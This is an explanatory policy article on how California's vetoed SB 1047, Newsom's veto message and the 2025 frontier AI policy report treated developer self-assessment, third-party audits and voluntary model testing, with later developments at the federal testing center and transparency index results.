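# Voluntary testing in Newsom's SB 1047 veto and the 2025 California frontier AI policy report

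## What did SB 1047 require, and what kinds of testing were at issue?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required their developers to test whether the models could cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and to hire outside auditors every year to check their compliance with the law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill and both houses of the Legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people use them.

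Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. The group published its advice the following June in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). That September Newsom signed SB 53, a second bill by Wiener, which requires developers to publish safety information but not to hire auditors. At each stage, the people involved had to decide how far the state could rely on a company's own account of its tests.

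### Models, tests and audits

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) summarizes the academics' definition of frontier models as the "most capable" subset of foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and serve as the base for many applications. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples.

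Such a list dates quickly, so Wiener's bill instead set a measurable threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train the model. The committee reproduced Wiener's argument that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with training compute, even though performance on any single task does not. The largest models of the day had used about 10^25 operations, and tests on them had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. Wiener reasoned that nobody could rule out such capabilities beyond 10^26 operations without testing. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that size is a poor indicator of risk, since a small model can be more dangerous than a large one, and that any threshold would be obsolete within a year.

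Who tests a model matters as much as which models are tested. In self-assessment, or first-party evaluation, the company that develops the model tests it. In second-party evaluation, the developer selects and pays an outside contractor. Third-party evaluation, as Newsom's working group uses the term, is testing by people with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, a news article on the group's report, said that in 2025 the leading companies usually evaluated their own models or hired contractors. Contractors may have deep access to the model, but they depend on the developer for their fee and perhaps for future work. University researchers are free of that dependence but often have no more access than any paying customer. Statutes tend to use "third party" more loosely, for anyone outside the company.

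Testing a model also differs from auditing a company's compliance. A tester might try to find out whether the model can walk a novice through making a pathogen. A compliance auditor checks whether the company did what the law or its own safety plan requires, such as running the tests it promised and keeping the records. A company with a weak plan could follow it fully, satisfy an auditor and still release a dangerous model.

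Most testing of frontier models in 2024 was voluntary. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". On that view, the bill required little new. But a company can shorten or drop a voluntary test when a competitor is about to release a product, and keep quiet about it. If the law requires the test, the company faces consequences for cutting it short or skipping it.

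The phrase "safe harbor" has two meanings in this debate. A researcher safe harbor protects outsiders from account bans and legal action when they test a model in good faith. A developer safe harbor relieves a company of liability or a legal duty if the company meets a stated condition, such as certification.

### The bill as the Legislature passed it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its enrolled version (the final text sent to the governor), applied to developers of "covered models". A newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as the developer reasonably assessed them. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model (adjusted it through further training) took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than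 $10 million.

From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, could have changed the compute thresholds but not the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, concluded from the near-final text in *Guide to SB 1047* that the $100 million figure would become the one that mattered as computing became cheaper, and that the agency could narrow the law's reach but not widen it. In June 2024 the bill covered no known model. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the threshold amount of compute.

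SB 1047 defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harm of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

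Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and switching off every copy under the developer's control. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, and this limit mattered to companies that release their models openly.

Before training, the developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out its protections against critical harm, a testing procedure, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The testing procedure had to account for the possibility that someone might modify the model after training, and the protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. Senior staff were responsible for carrying out the protocol. The developer had to publish a redacted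 copy, and the state attorney general could demand the full one.

SB 1047 also required developers to test their models. Before offering a model to anyone else, or using it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, a developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to record the tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, though no outsider gained a right to see the records or use the model. The developer then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and it could not use or release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. The developer made that judgment without needing official approval for a release, but the attorney general could contest it in court.

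Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. A court applying this standard would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Under the bill these considerations were relevant but not conclusive, so a good protocol would have counted in a company's favor without making it immune from liability.

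From January 1, 2026, each developer would also have had to hire a "third-party auditor" every year to conduct an independent audit of its compliance. The auditor could read unredacted material. The audit report had to assess the steps the developer had taken to comply, identify any violations and examine internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance had real authority. The developer would then publish a redacted version. The bill did not require the auditor to test the model. Because the developer chose and paid the auditor, the auditor was closer to a second-party contractor than to an independent "third party" as the working group later used the term. The state's binding rules on auditors' independence were not due until January 1, 2027, so the first year's audits would have relied on "best practices for auditors", which the bill did not define.

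The Government Operations Agency would have written those rules, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the remaining two members. Nobody with a financial interest in a company regulated by the board could have served. The board would have approved regulations and guidance, but would not have tested models or cleared them for release.

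The attorney general would have enforced the bill. Developers would have had to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report any safety incident within 72 hours. The bill would have protected employees who brought concerns to the attorney general from retaliation. A developer could have been fined only if its violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Fines would have been capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For violations without such harm or threat, the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the bar for an injunction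 under California law "high but reachable when truly necessary" in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

### How the treatment of self-assessment changed

The bill went through ten amended versions between its introduction and its enrollment, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), and the role of the developer's own judgment changed more than once. The early versions gave that judgment far more weight. In the text that the Senate Judiciary Committee examined in April 2024, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. A developer that could do this certified it under penalty of perjury to a proposed new office, the Frontier Model Division, and was then exempt from most of the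 bill's safeguards. Otherwise, it had to put the safeguards in place, train the model and test it, after which it could try for the determination again.

The digests of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that Wiener renamed this device the "limited duty exemption" and then relaxed its standard, so that a developer had only to give "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked hazardous capabilities. By June the bill contained a concrete test. A developer could claim the exemption, in effect a safe harbor, by certifying that it expected its model to score lower than a comparison model on all the relevant benchmarks and to be no more capable in general. The comparison model could be either one outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or one that already had an exemption, so one company's judgment about its own model could become the standard for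 another company's. A developer that made a good-faith error stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

The companies that the exemption was supposed to help criticized it. The California Chamber of Commerce called it a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to make the determination before training a model, but has to train the model to learn what it can do. This was partly overstated, since a developer that could not make the determination could still train the model under the safeguards. But the Assembly privacy committee agreed that it was confusing to assess a model "before it exists". It also objected that the whole bill rested on the assumption that models above a certain size are risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely. On June 18 the committee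 removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to write a protocol and assess the risks.

The same committee made outside audits compulsory, where the earlier text had provided only for an optional scheme to accredit auditors. Under the committee's proposal, from January 1, 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before it could use or release a covered model. By July the digest described an annual audit instead, and the August 19 text moved the start to January 1, 2026. Despite the earlier start date, the enrolled bill was in one respect weaker than the June proposal, because a developer could release a model without a certificate and be audited later.

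The August amendments also loosened other parts of the bill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had suggested many of the amendments, according to thezvi's guide. Calvin's overview lists the main ones. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and limited fines to cases of harm or imminent risk. Because testing often involves trying something and adjusting, developers no longer had to specify their tests before training and only had to record them before release. In exchange, the public gained access to redacted protocols and audit reports, which would have gone to the Frontier Model Division under the previous version. The final bill required self-assessment, which developers could have used under the version from the start of the year to avoid the bill's duties.

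### A worked example

SB 1047 would have covered a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing power cost $150 million, but not if it cost $90 million.

The company's own staff can do all the required testing, though they may bring in a contractor or invite academics. The auditor that the company hires then checks the testing. If the company promised in its protocol to test whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, the auditor compares the test records with that promise and may, but need not, run the test again. The auditor can also question whether the test was adequate, because the bill requires a testing procedure that takes reasonable care to detect unreasonable risks.

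The company must keep the detailed test results for as long as the model is available and for five years afterward. Thezvi's guide says developers would have to publish their test results, but the enrolled text only requires them to record and retain the results. The auditor can read them as far as the audit requires. The company must send the attorney general a statement of the assessment's outcome within 30 days of the model's first release, and the attorney general can demand the full protocol and audit report. The public sees redacted versions of those two documents, and the company may make redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information.

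Under SB 1047, a company that wrote no protocol, ran no tests and hired no auditor would be in breach from the day training started. An employee could tell the attorney general, who could seek an injunction, but the company would pay no fine unless someone was harmed or a threat was imminent. If the model then contributed to a catastrophe because of the violation, the fine would be at most $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one, on top of damages and possibly punitive damages. These fines are small compared with a disaster costing $500 million or more. thezvi points out that a negligent company would face a lawsuit for damages under existing law anyway. On that reading, the bill's main addition was transparency, because regulators, and later a court, could judge the company's actions against a written plan and test records.

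### Chronology

- February 7, 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047. The Senate passes it on May 21 by 32 votes to 1.
- June 18, 2024: The Assembly privacy committee removes the limited duty exemption and proposes compulsory audits from 2028.
- August 28–29, 2024: The Assembly passes the amended bill, with audits from 2026, by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agrees by 30 to 9.
- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes the bill. Two Democratic members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, welcome the decision, as Bustamante (2024) reports in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*.
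- June 17, 2025: Newsom's working group publishes its final report, which, according to the Governor of California (2025), takes in public comments on a draft from March.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- September 2026: California enacts laws on AI auditors, among them SB 813, under which the state designates "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems.

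## What did Newsom's veto say about testing?

Newsom (2024) wrote very little about testing in his SB 1047 veto message to the State Senate. He objected to which models the bill covered and to the evidence behind it, but he did not mention the tests or yearly audits that the bill required. His closest reference to testing was one sentence about the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that had recently arranged to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He may have wanted testing to stay voluntary, or he may have wanted a different law that also required it.

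### The objections

Newsom called it "key to the debate" whether a law should select models by the cost and computation used to develop them or by their "actual risks". SB 1047 used both. It applied cost and compute thresholds to decide which developers had duties, then required those developers to test how dangerous their models were. A law that applied only to risky models would require someone to assess every model first, including small ones, and Newsom did not say who would do that.

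He also argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He gave no example. In a post quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the commentator Ashwinee Panda expected dangerous capabilities to spread to small models through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. A distilled model that cost $5 million to train would have fallen far below the bill's thresholds, but SB 1047 would have required tests of the larger model it imitated. Newsom's objection is therefore a good reason to test smaller models too, rather than to reject tests of the largest.

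Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether an AI system is deployed in "high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. SB 1047 would have covered a large model that answers customer-service questions but not a small one that helps run an electrical grid. Newsom signed two bills that month that regulate AI by how it is used. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), one requires health insurers' AI to base its decisions on the patient's own clinical history, and the other requires health care providers to tell patients when generative AI has produced clinical messages to them.

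thezvi replied that SB 1047 did not restrict functions at all. It asked whether a model was safe to release, and after that customers could use it for whatever they liked. For catastrophic risks this is the better argument. A person who wants help making a pathogen will not register a high-risk use, and a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot control what people do with it. The place of deployment matters much more for mistakes in medicine or lending, but SB 1047 was not about those.

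Newsom's last objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, which presumably means a study of how fast AI is improving and where it is heading. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and cited the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers. Bengio had called the bill "technically sound legislation" in an article for Fortune (2024). Expert support is not a trajectory analysis, but Wiener did make a claim about trajectory when he argued that performance rises with training compute, and Newsom did not say what was wrong with that argument.

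Newsom added that regulation must keep pace with a technology "still in its infancy". SB 1047 partly addressed this concern, because it would have let the state revise the compute thresholds.

### What Newsom endorsed and what he left out

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". He also disagreed with the view that the state had no role in regulating national security risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), OpenAI had made a similar argument against the bill, saying that such risks were more a matter for the federal government. Newsom thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence.

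These are strong statements for a veto message, but they lack the details that SB 1047 supplied. Newsom did not say who must adopt the protocols, whether anyone outside the company would read them, or how the state would learn that a company had broken its own. In a statement that thezvi quotes, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the core of the bill was that developers would have to produce meaningful safety policies and that there would be "some way of checking they're following their own policies". Newsom endorsed such policies but did not include a way to check that companies follow them.

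Newsom did not discuss third-party audits, developers' assessments of their own models, or safe harbors for researchers or developers. In summarizing the bill, he mentioned only "certain safeguards and policies" and the Board of Frontier Models, and he made no specific complaint about the board. He is unlikely to have overlooked the audits, which Fortune (2024) had described in July in an article about the fight over the bill. But his silence does not show that he approved of them, because a governor need not list every objection to a bill he vetoes.

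### The US AI Safety Institute and its successor

Newsom mentioned the institute as one of several expert efforts he considered "rooted in science and fact", and wrote that it was developing guidance on national security risks. The institute was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration had set it up, after a 2023 executive order, to develop tests and guidelines for AI.

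The U.S. AI Safety Institute had also begun to arrange its own tests. On August 29, 2024, as the Legislature was finishing its votes on SB 1047, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give it access to major new models before and after public release. They would study together how to evaluate the models' capabilities and risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the agreements came amid a growing push for regulation, such as the California bill.

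Under this arrangement, a public body would examine the model itself, whereas SB 1047's auditors would have examined the company's compliance. But the institute depended on the companies' consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the agreements as not legally binding. Newsom did not mention the agreements, although they were a month old and would have been the obvious example for arguing that voluntary testing was enough.

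The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its name and purpose. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SSTI, a technology policy nonprofit, reported that the Commerce Department wanted CAISI to be the industry's main government contact for testing. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name reflects an executive order that, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), directed the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

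The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its earlier agreements. Developers often give the center versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, so evaluators can see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

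Companies still choose whether to take part in testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes "voluntary agreements" with developers and a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. In August 2026 the White House finalized voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The White House did not publish the testing framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

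By November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the center's findings to suit technology companies, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

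Newsom could not have foreseen this in 2024, so it doesn't show what he intended. But it does weaken the case for leaving frontier model testing to the federal government. A state that did so today would depend on companies' consent and on a center that no longer publishes its findings.

### The announcement of the expert group

On the day of the veto, the California Governor's Office named three people to help the state develop "workable guardrails". They were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Newsom asked for the trajectory analysis he had found missing from the bill and promised to return to the subject with the Legislature in its next session.

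Unlike the veto message, the announcement specifies that the experts were to analyze "frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks". This focus seems odd because Newsom had faulted SB 1047 in the message for looking only at the largest models, yet on the same day he asked his advisers to concentrate on much the same group.

He also said that the state's Office of Emergency Services was already working with companies that develop frontier models to analyze risks to energy infrastructure. Newsom told the office to assess water systems the following year and communications after that, and he signed SB 896, which legally requires it to do such risk analysis. These studies concern what AI might do to the state's infrastructure. They don't require anyone to test a particular model before its release, and the announcement contains nothing about audits or outside evaluators. When the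 experts' report appeared in June 2025, Newsom presented it as the "empirical, science-based analysis" that he had requested.

### Did Newsom prefer voluntary testing?

The veto left testing voluntary, and Senator Scott Wiener made this central to his reply. In a statement from his office, he said the large AI companies had made "admirable commitments" to monitor and reduce risks, but that such commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He said companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

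Wiener was right about testing. Without SB 1047, no California law required a company to check a frontier model for catastrophic capabilities before releasing it. But Wiener's claim goes too far if taken literally. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, pointed out after the veto that developers already had to exercise reasonable care or risk liability, and Newsom had just signed more than a dozen other AI bills.

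The veto left testing voluntary, but that does not prove Newsom wanted it to be. A California governor has to accept or reject a policy bill as a whole, so he could not have struck out the thresholds and kept the tests. He said protocols "must be adopted", which people do not usually say about something optional. He also did not praise the companies' existing commitments, and his complaint about small models would, if he followed it through, require more developers to test.

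He was also willing to bind developers in other ways. That season he signed AB 2013, which from January 2026 requires anyone who offers a new generative AI system to Californians to publish a summary of its training data. The text that thezvi reproduces exempts certain security, aviation and military systems but not small developers, which is consistent with Newsom's complaint about size thresholds. But AB 2013 only requires disclosure, and developers describe their own data without an outside audit.

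thezvi thought that Newsom's stated reasons could not be his real ones. On his reading, SB 1047 mainly required anyone who spent $100 million on a model to create, publish and follow a safety protocol, so Newsom had endorsed the heart of the bill he was rejecting. This summary passes over the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom could consistently have wanted protocols and disliked the rest, though he didn't say so.

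thezvi's other argument is harder to answer. Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect" only weeks earlier, and a bill that also covered small models would surely have worried him more. Wiener added that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the text. Even allies of the veto seemed to have a different bill in mind. Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", whose models he had just suggested might be as dangerous as the large ones.

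thezvi suspected that concern for the industry, lobbying or presidential ambition better explained the veto. He inferred this from the weakness of the official reasons and had no direct evidence of Newsom's motives. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticized the bill, at least believed that Newsom meant to regulate AI later. Ball was right about that. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, and the California Governor's Office (2025) said that it built on the experts' recommendations. But SB 53 also defines frontier models by training compute, which suggests that the threshold had not been a decisive obstacle. Newsom evidently accepted some binding duties for developers, and in 2024 he had not taken a public position on who should check that they met them.

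### The case for the veto

Li had published a fuller case against SB 1047 than Newsom's less than eight weeks before he named her as an adviser. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that the bill would make developers liable for misuse they could not predict, which would push them to act defensively. She feared that its shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would discourage programmers from building on open models, because somebody might delete the software they relied on. She thought university researchers would suffer most, since they need access to such models and cannot afford to train their own. She also called the threshold arbitrary and complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Like Newsom, she did not criticize the audits, and she wrote that she was "not anti-AI governance".

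Some of this criticism does not fit the bill that reached Newsom. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, so no company would have had to delete a model from a university's computers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Li that the bill did not require developers to predict every use. It required reasonable safeguards against a short list of extreme harms, and companies had already promised much of this voluntarily at the White House and in Seoul. These points answer the charge that the bill demanded the impossible, but they leave open whether a company facing new legal risks would keep publishing its models' weights, which academics need.

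Stanford law professor Mark Lemley explained the companies' concern about costs in the law school's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*. Google can afford a compliance department, but a startup may not be able to, and a company that releases its code openly cannot track how others change it. Lemley thought compliance would remain a significant burden even after the amendments. The $100 million threshold would have spared most startups, at least as developers of new models, so the burden would have fallen mainly on large companies and the few smaller ones with very expensive training runs.

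thezvi looked for evidence of wider economic harm in share prices. On September 17, traders on the prediction market Polymarket cut the bill's chances from 46 to 20 percent, yet he found no substantial movement in technology stocks. Nor did he find any on the first trading day after the veto. If investors had expected SB 1047 to slow AI down, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia should have risen on the news. But share prices reveal little about university groups and small open-source projects, which were Li's main concern.

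Newsom could have made a stronger argument about testing itself. SB 1047's audits would have begun before the state's binding rules on auditors' independence took effect, so a favorable report from an auditor the developer had chosen and paid might have reassured the public too much. Newsom did worry about a "false sense of security", but he attributed it to the bill's exclusion of some models.

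## How far did the working group trust developers' own assessments?

Newsom's academic advisers considered developers the best source of information about frontier models but wanted people outside the companies to check that information. Bommasani and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". It goes further than the veto message, in which Newsom did not say who would check developers.

### How the group worked

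Li, Cuéllar and Chayes led the group, with help from scholars at their institutions. The lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. Two dozen experts reviewed a draft, which the group released in March 2025 with a form for public comments. The group received more than 60 comments, at least a quarter each from universities, businesses and civil society groups.

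When the final version appeared in June, President Trump was pushing a spending bill with a ten-year moratorium on state laws against the misuse of AI, according to *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), from Governor Newsom's office.

Li had written against SB 1047, but the group's report "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation". It offers principles that lawmakers may use or ignore. The group's three leaders wrote as individual scholars, not on behalf of their institutions.

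The group ran no new tests of models for the trajectory analysis that Newsom had requested. It drew on published research, companies' own documents and historical cases, and relied heavily on an international review of AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio. From that review, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that experts disagree about whether capabilities will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with partial evidence for each view. The group did not give Newsom a single forecast, but argued that lawmakers can act on predictions and past experience without waiting for harm. It thought the science of testing AI was too immature to offer anything like medicine's randomized trials.

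### The argument for checking

The argument starts from the premise that developers know the most about what their models can do and how they might go wrong, because they train and test the models and use them before anyone else. A state that ignored this expertise would make worse rules.

But companies also need to earn a return on their investment, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about risks or play them down. Even a company that wants to be open may withhold information if its competitors do.

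Bommasani and colleagues therefore want the state to require more disclosure, mostly to the public, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm. They recognize that disclosure can conflict with privacy, security, trade secrets, free speech and innovation. But they argue that the industry discloses so little that it could publish much more with almost no harm to those interests, since companies already produce much of the information for their own use. That is plausible for general facts about risks and safeguards, but the group asserts it without measuring the effects.

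Disclosure alone would not be enough, because a company's account of its tests can be misleading or honestly mistaken. The group considers developers "simply inadequate" to understand all the risks of their own models, which is part of its case for outside evaluators. It also wants to protect whistleblowers, because an employee might know that a company released a model without following its own safety policy, which may not be illegal.

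Some scholars worry about "transparency washing", in which governments and companies pursue disclosure as an end in itself and nothing else changes. Bommasani and colleagues reply that public disclosure makes real accountability more likely, particularly if there are clear standards and a plan for analyzing the information and using it to make decisions. They leave that plan to lawmakers, and without one, a company could publish a safety report that no official reads.

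### The tobacco and oil cases

The group's main evidence that companies hide risks comes from two older industries, one of them tobacco. In the 1950s, researchers found strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and one executive described doubt as "our product."

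The first federal warning on cigarette packs, in 1966, was the single line that tobacco companies had lobbied for. They also fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on each pack. Lawsuits eventually forced them to share what they knew. A 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

The oil industry knew about climate change early too. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and possible melting of the ice caps. Bommasani and colleagues, citing a 2023 article in the journal *Science*, write that ExxonMobil's researchers modeled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy. The company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. An engineer warned the institute's task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt".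 Six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that minimized climate risks.

These cases show that companies with a lot to lose have misled the public about dangers they understood. They are weaker evidence for the group's further conclusion that independent assessment would have led to better policy. Independent scientists had already found that smoking kills, and ExxonMobil's projections matched those of academics. Outsiders did not know that the companies privately agreed with these findings, but the companies could have revealed this by publishing their internal research. The cases therefore support disclosure more directly than they support outside testing.

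The case for outside testing is stronger in AI than it was for tobacco or fossil fuels. Doctors could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, and climate scientists could measure the atmosphere without ExxonMobil's. But nobody outside an AI company can test an unreleased model unless the company agrees, so independent researchers may not be able to identify its risks by themselves.

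AI companies may also not know whether their models have dangerous capabilities. Tobacco executives hid a fact that their own scientists had established, whereas Bommasani and colleagues describe current methods of evaluating AI as "nascent and ad hoc". A company that reports no dangerous capability may be lying, or it may have run a poor test. Outside checks would be useful in both situations, though the tobacco and oil cases are evidence only about lying.

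Two cases also cannot show how often companies conceal risks. The group looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. This is a sensible way to learn about regulation, but it does not produce a representative sample of industries. The group added short accounts of pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts to show that regulation can work. Some commenters complained that it had left out policies that failed.

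### The commenters' objection

Other commenters thought the comparison with tobacco and oil companies was unfair. Those companies hid their research, whereas AI developers publish safety reports and risk management plans, invite people to attack their models to find flaws, and sometimes release the models themselves. The commenters concluded that AI companies were more cooperative and did not deserve the same suspicion.

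Bommasani and colleagues list this objection among the "valuable alternative perspectives" they received and say they hold different views on many of them, but they do not answer it directly. They come closest in a passage introducing the historical cases, where they deny that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies and note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. They write that "only time will bear out" whether real accountability will match these declarations.

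This rightly concedes most of the factual point, but the commenters' conclusion does not follow from it. A company that discloses a lot still chooses what to disclose, and readers cannot tell what it left out.

The objection has become stronger in one respect since 2025, because companies now publish more about misuse. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes AI companies as rushing toward greater transparency. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that recommends what companies should disclose, and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it. Their example is a report in which Anthropic described misuse it had disrupted, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. A tobacco company probably wouldn't volunteer anything similar. Still, Anthropic chose the cases, and they concern what other people did with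 its models rather than mistakes in its own safety tests.

### What AI companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is more direct evidence, since it covers AI companies themselves. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 one-point indicators, from the sources of training data to the number of people who use a model. Two researchers score every indicator separately, and the company can then contest the result. A developer earns points for disclosure, whether or not its practices are good, so clearly describing a weak safeguard can score as well as clearly describing a strong one.

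The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, used only information that companies had already made public, and the average score was 37 out of 100. For the 2024 edition, 14 companies submitted reports about themselves, and the average rose to 58. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 scores in the areas they thought most in need of improvement: 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for measures to reduce risk, and 15 percent for effects on society and the economy. These scores support the claim that companies leave important gaps in what they disclose, but they make the industry look more secretive than the overall average does.

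The working group was also partly citing its own members' work. Bommasani and Percy Liang, a senior adviser to the group, both helped write the index. Companies can contest their scores, which gives some protection against bias, but the researchers still choose what to score.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies at an average of about 41. The table compares some of the results with those for 2024.

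| What companies disclose | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How they obtain training data | 32% | 31% |
| Risks | 47% | 32% |
| Measures to reduce risk | 31% | 37% |
| Downstream impact | 15% | 29% |
| All indicators | 58% | 41% |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presents the lower average as a loss of transparency, while noting that the criteria had changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. Only seven companies submitted reports, so the researchers had to search public documents for information about the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The two averages are therefore not a reliable measure of how much the companies' transparency changed.

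Some companies, however, became less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not.

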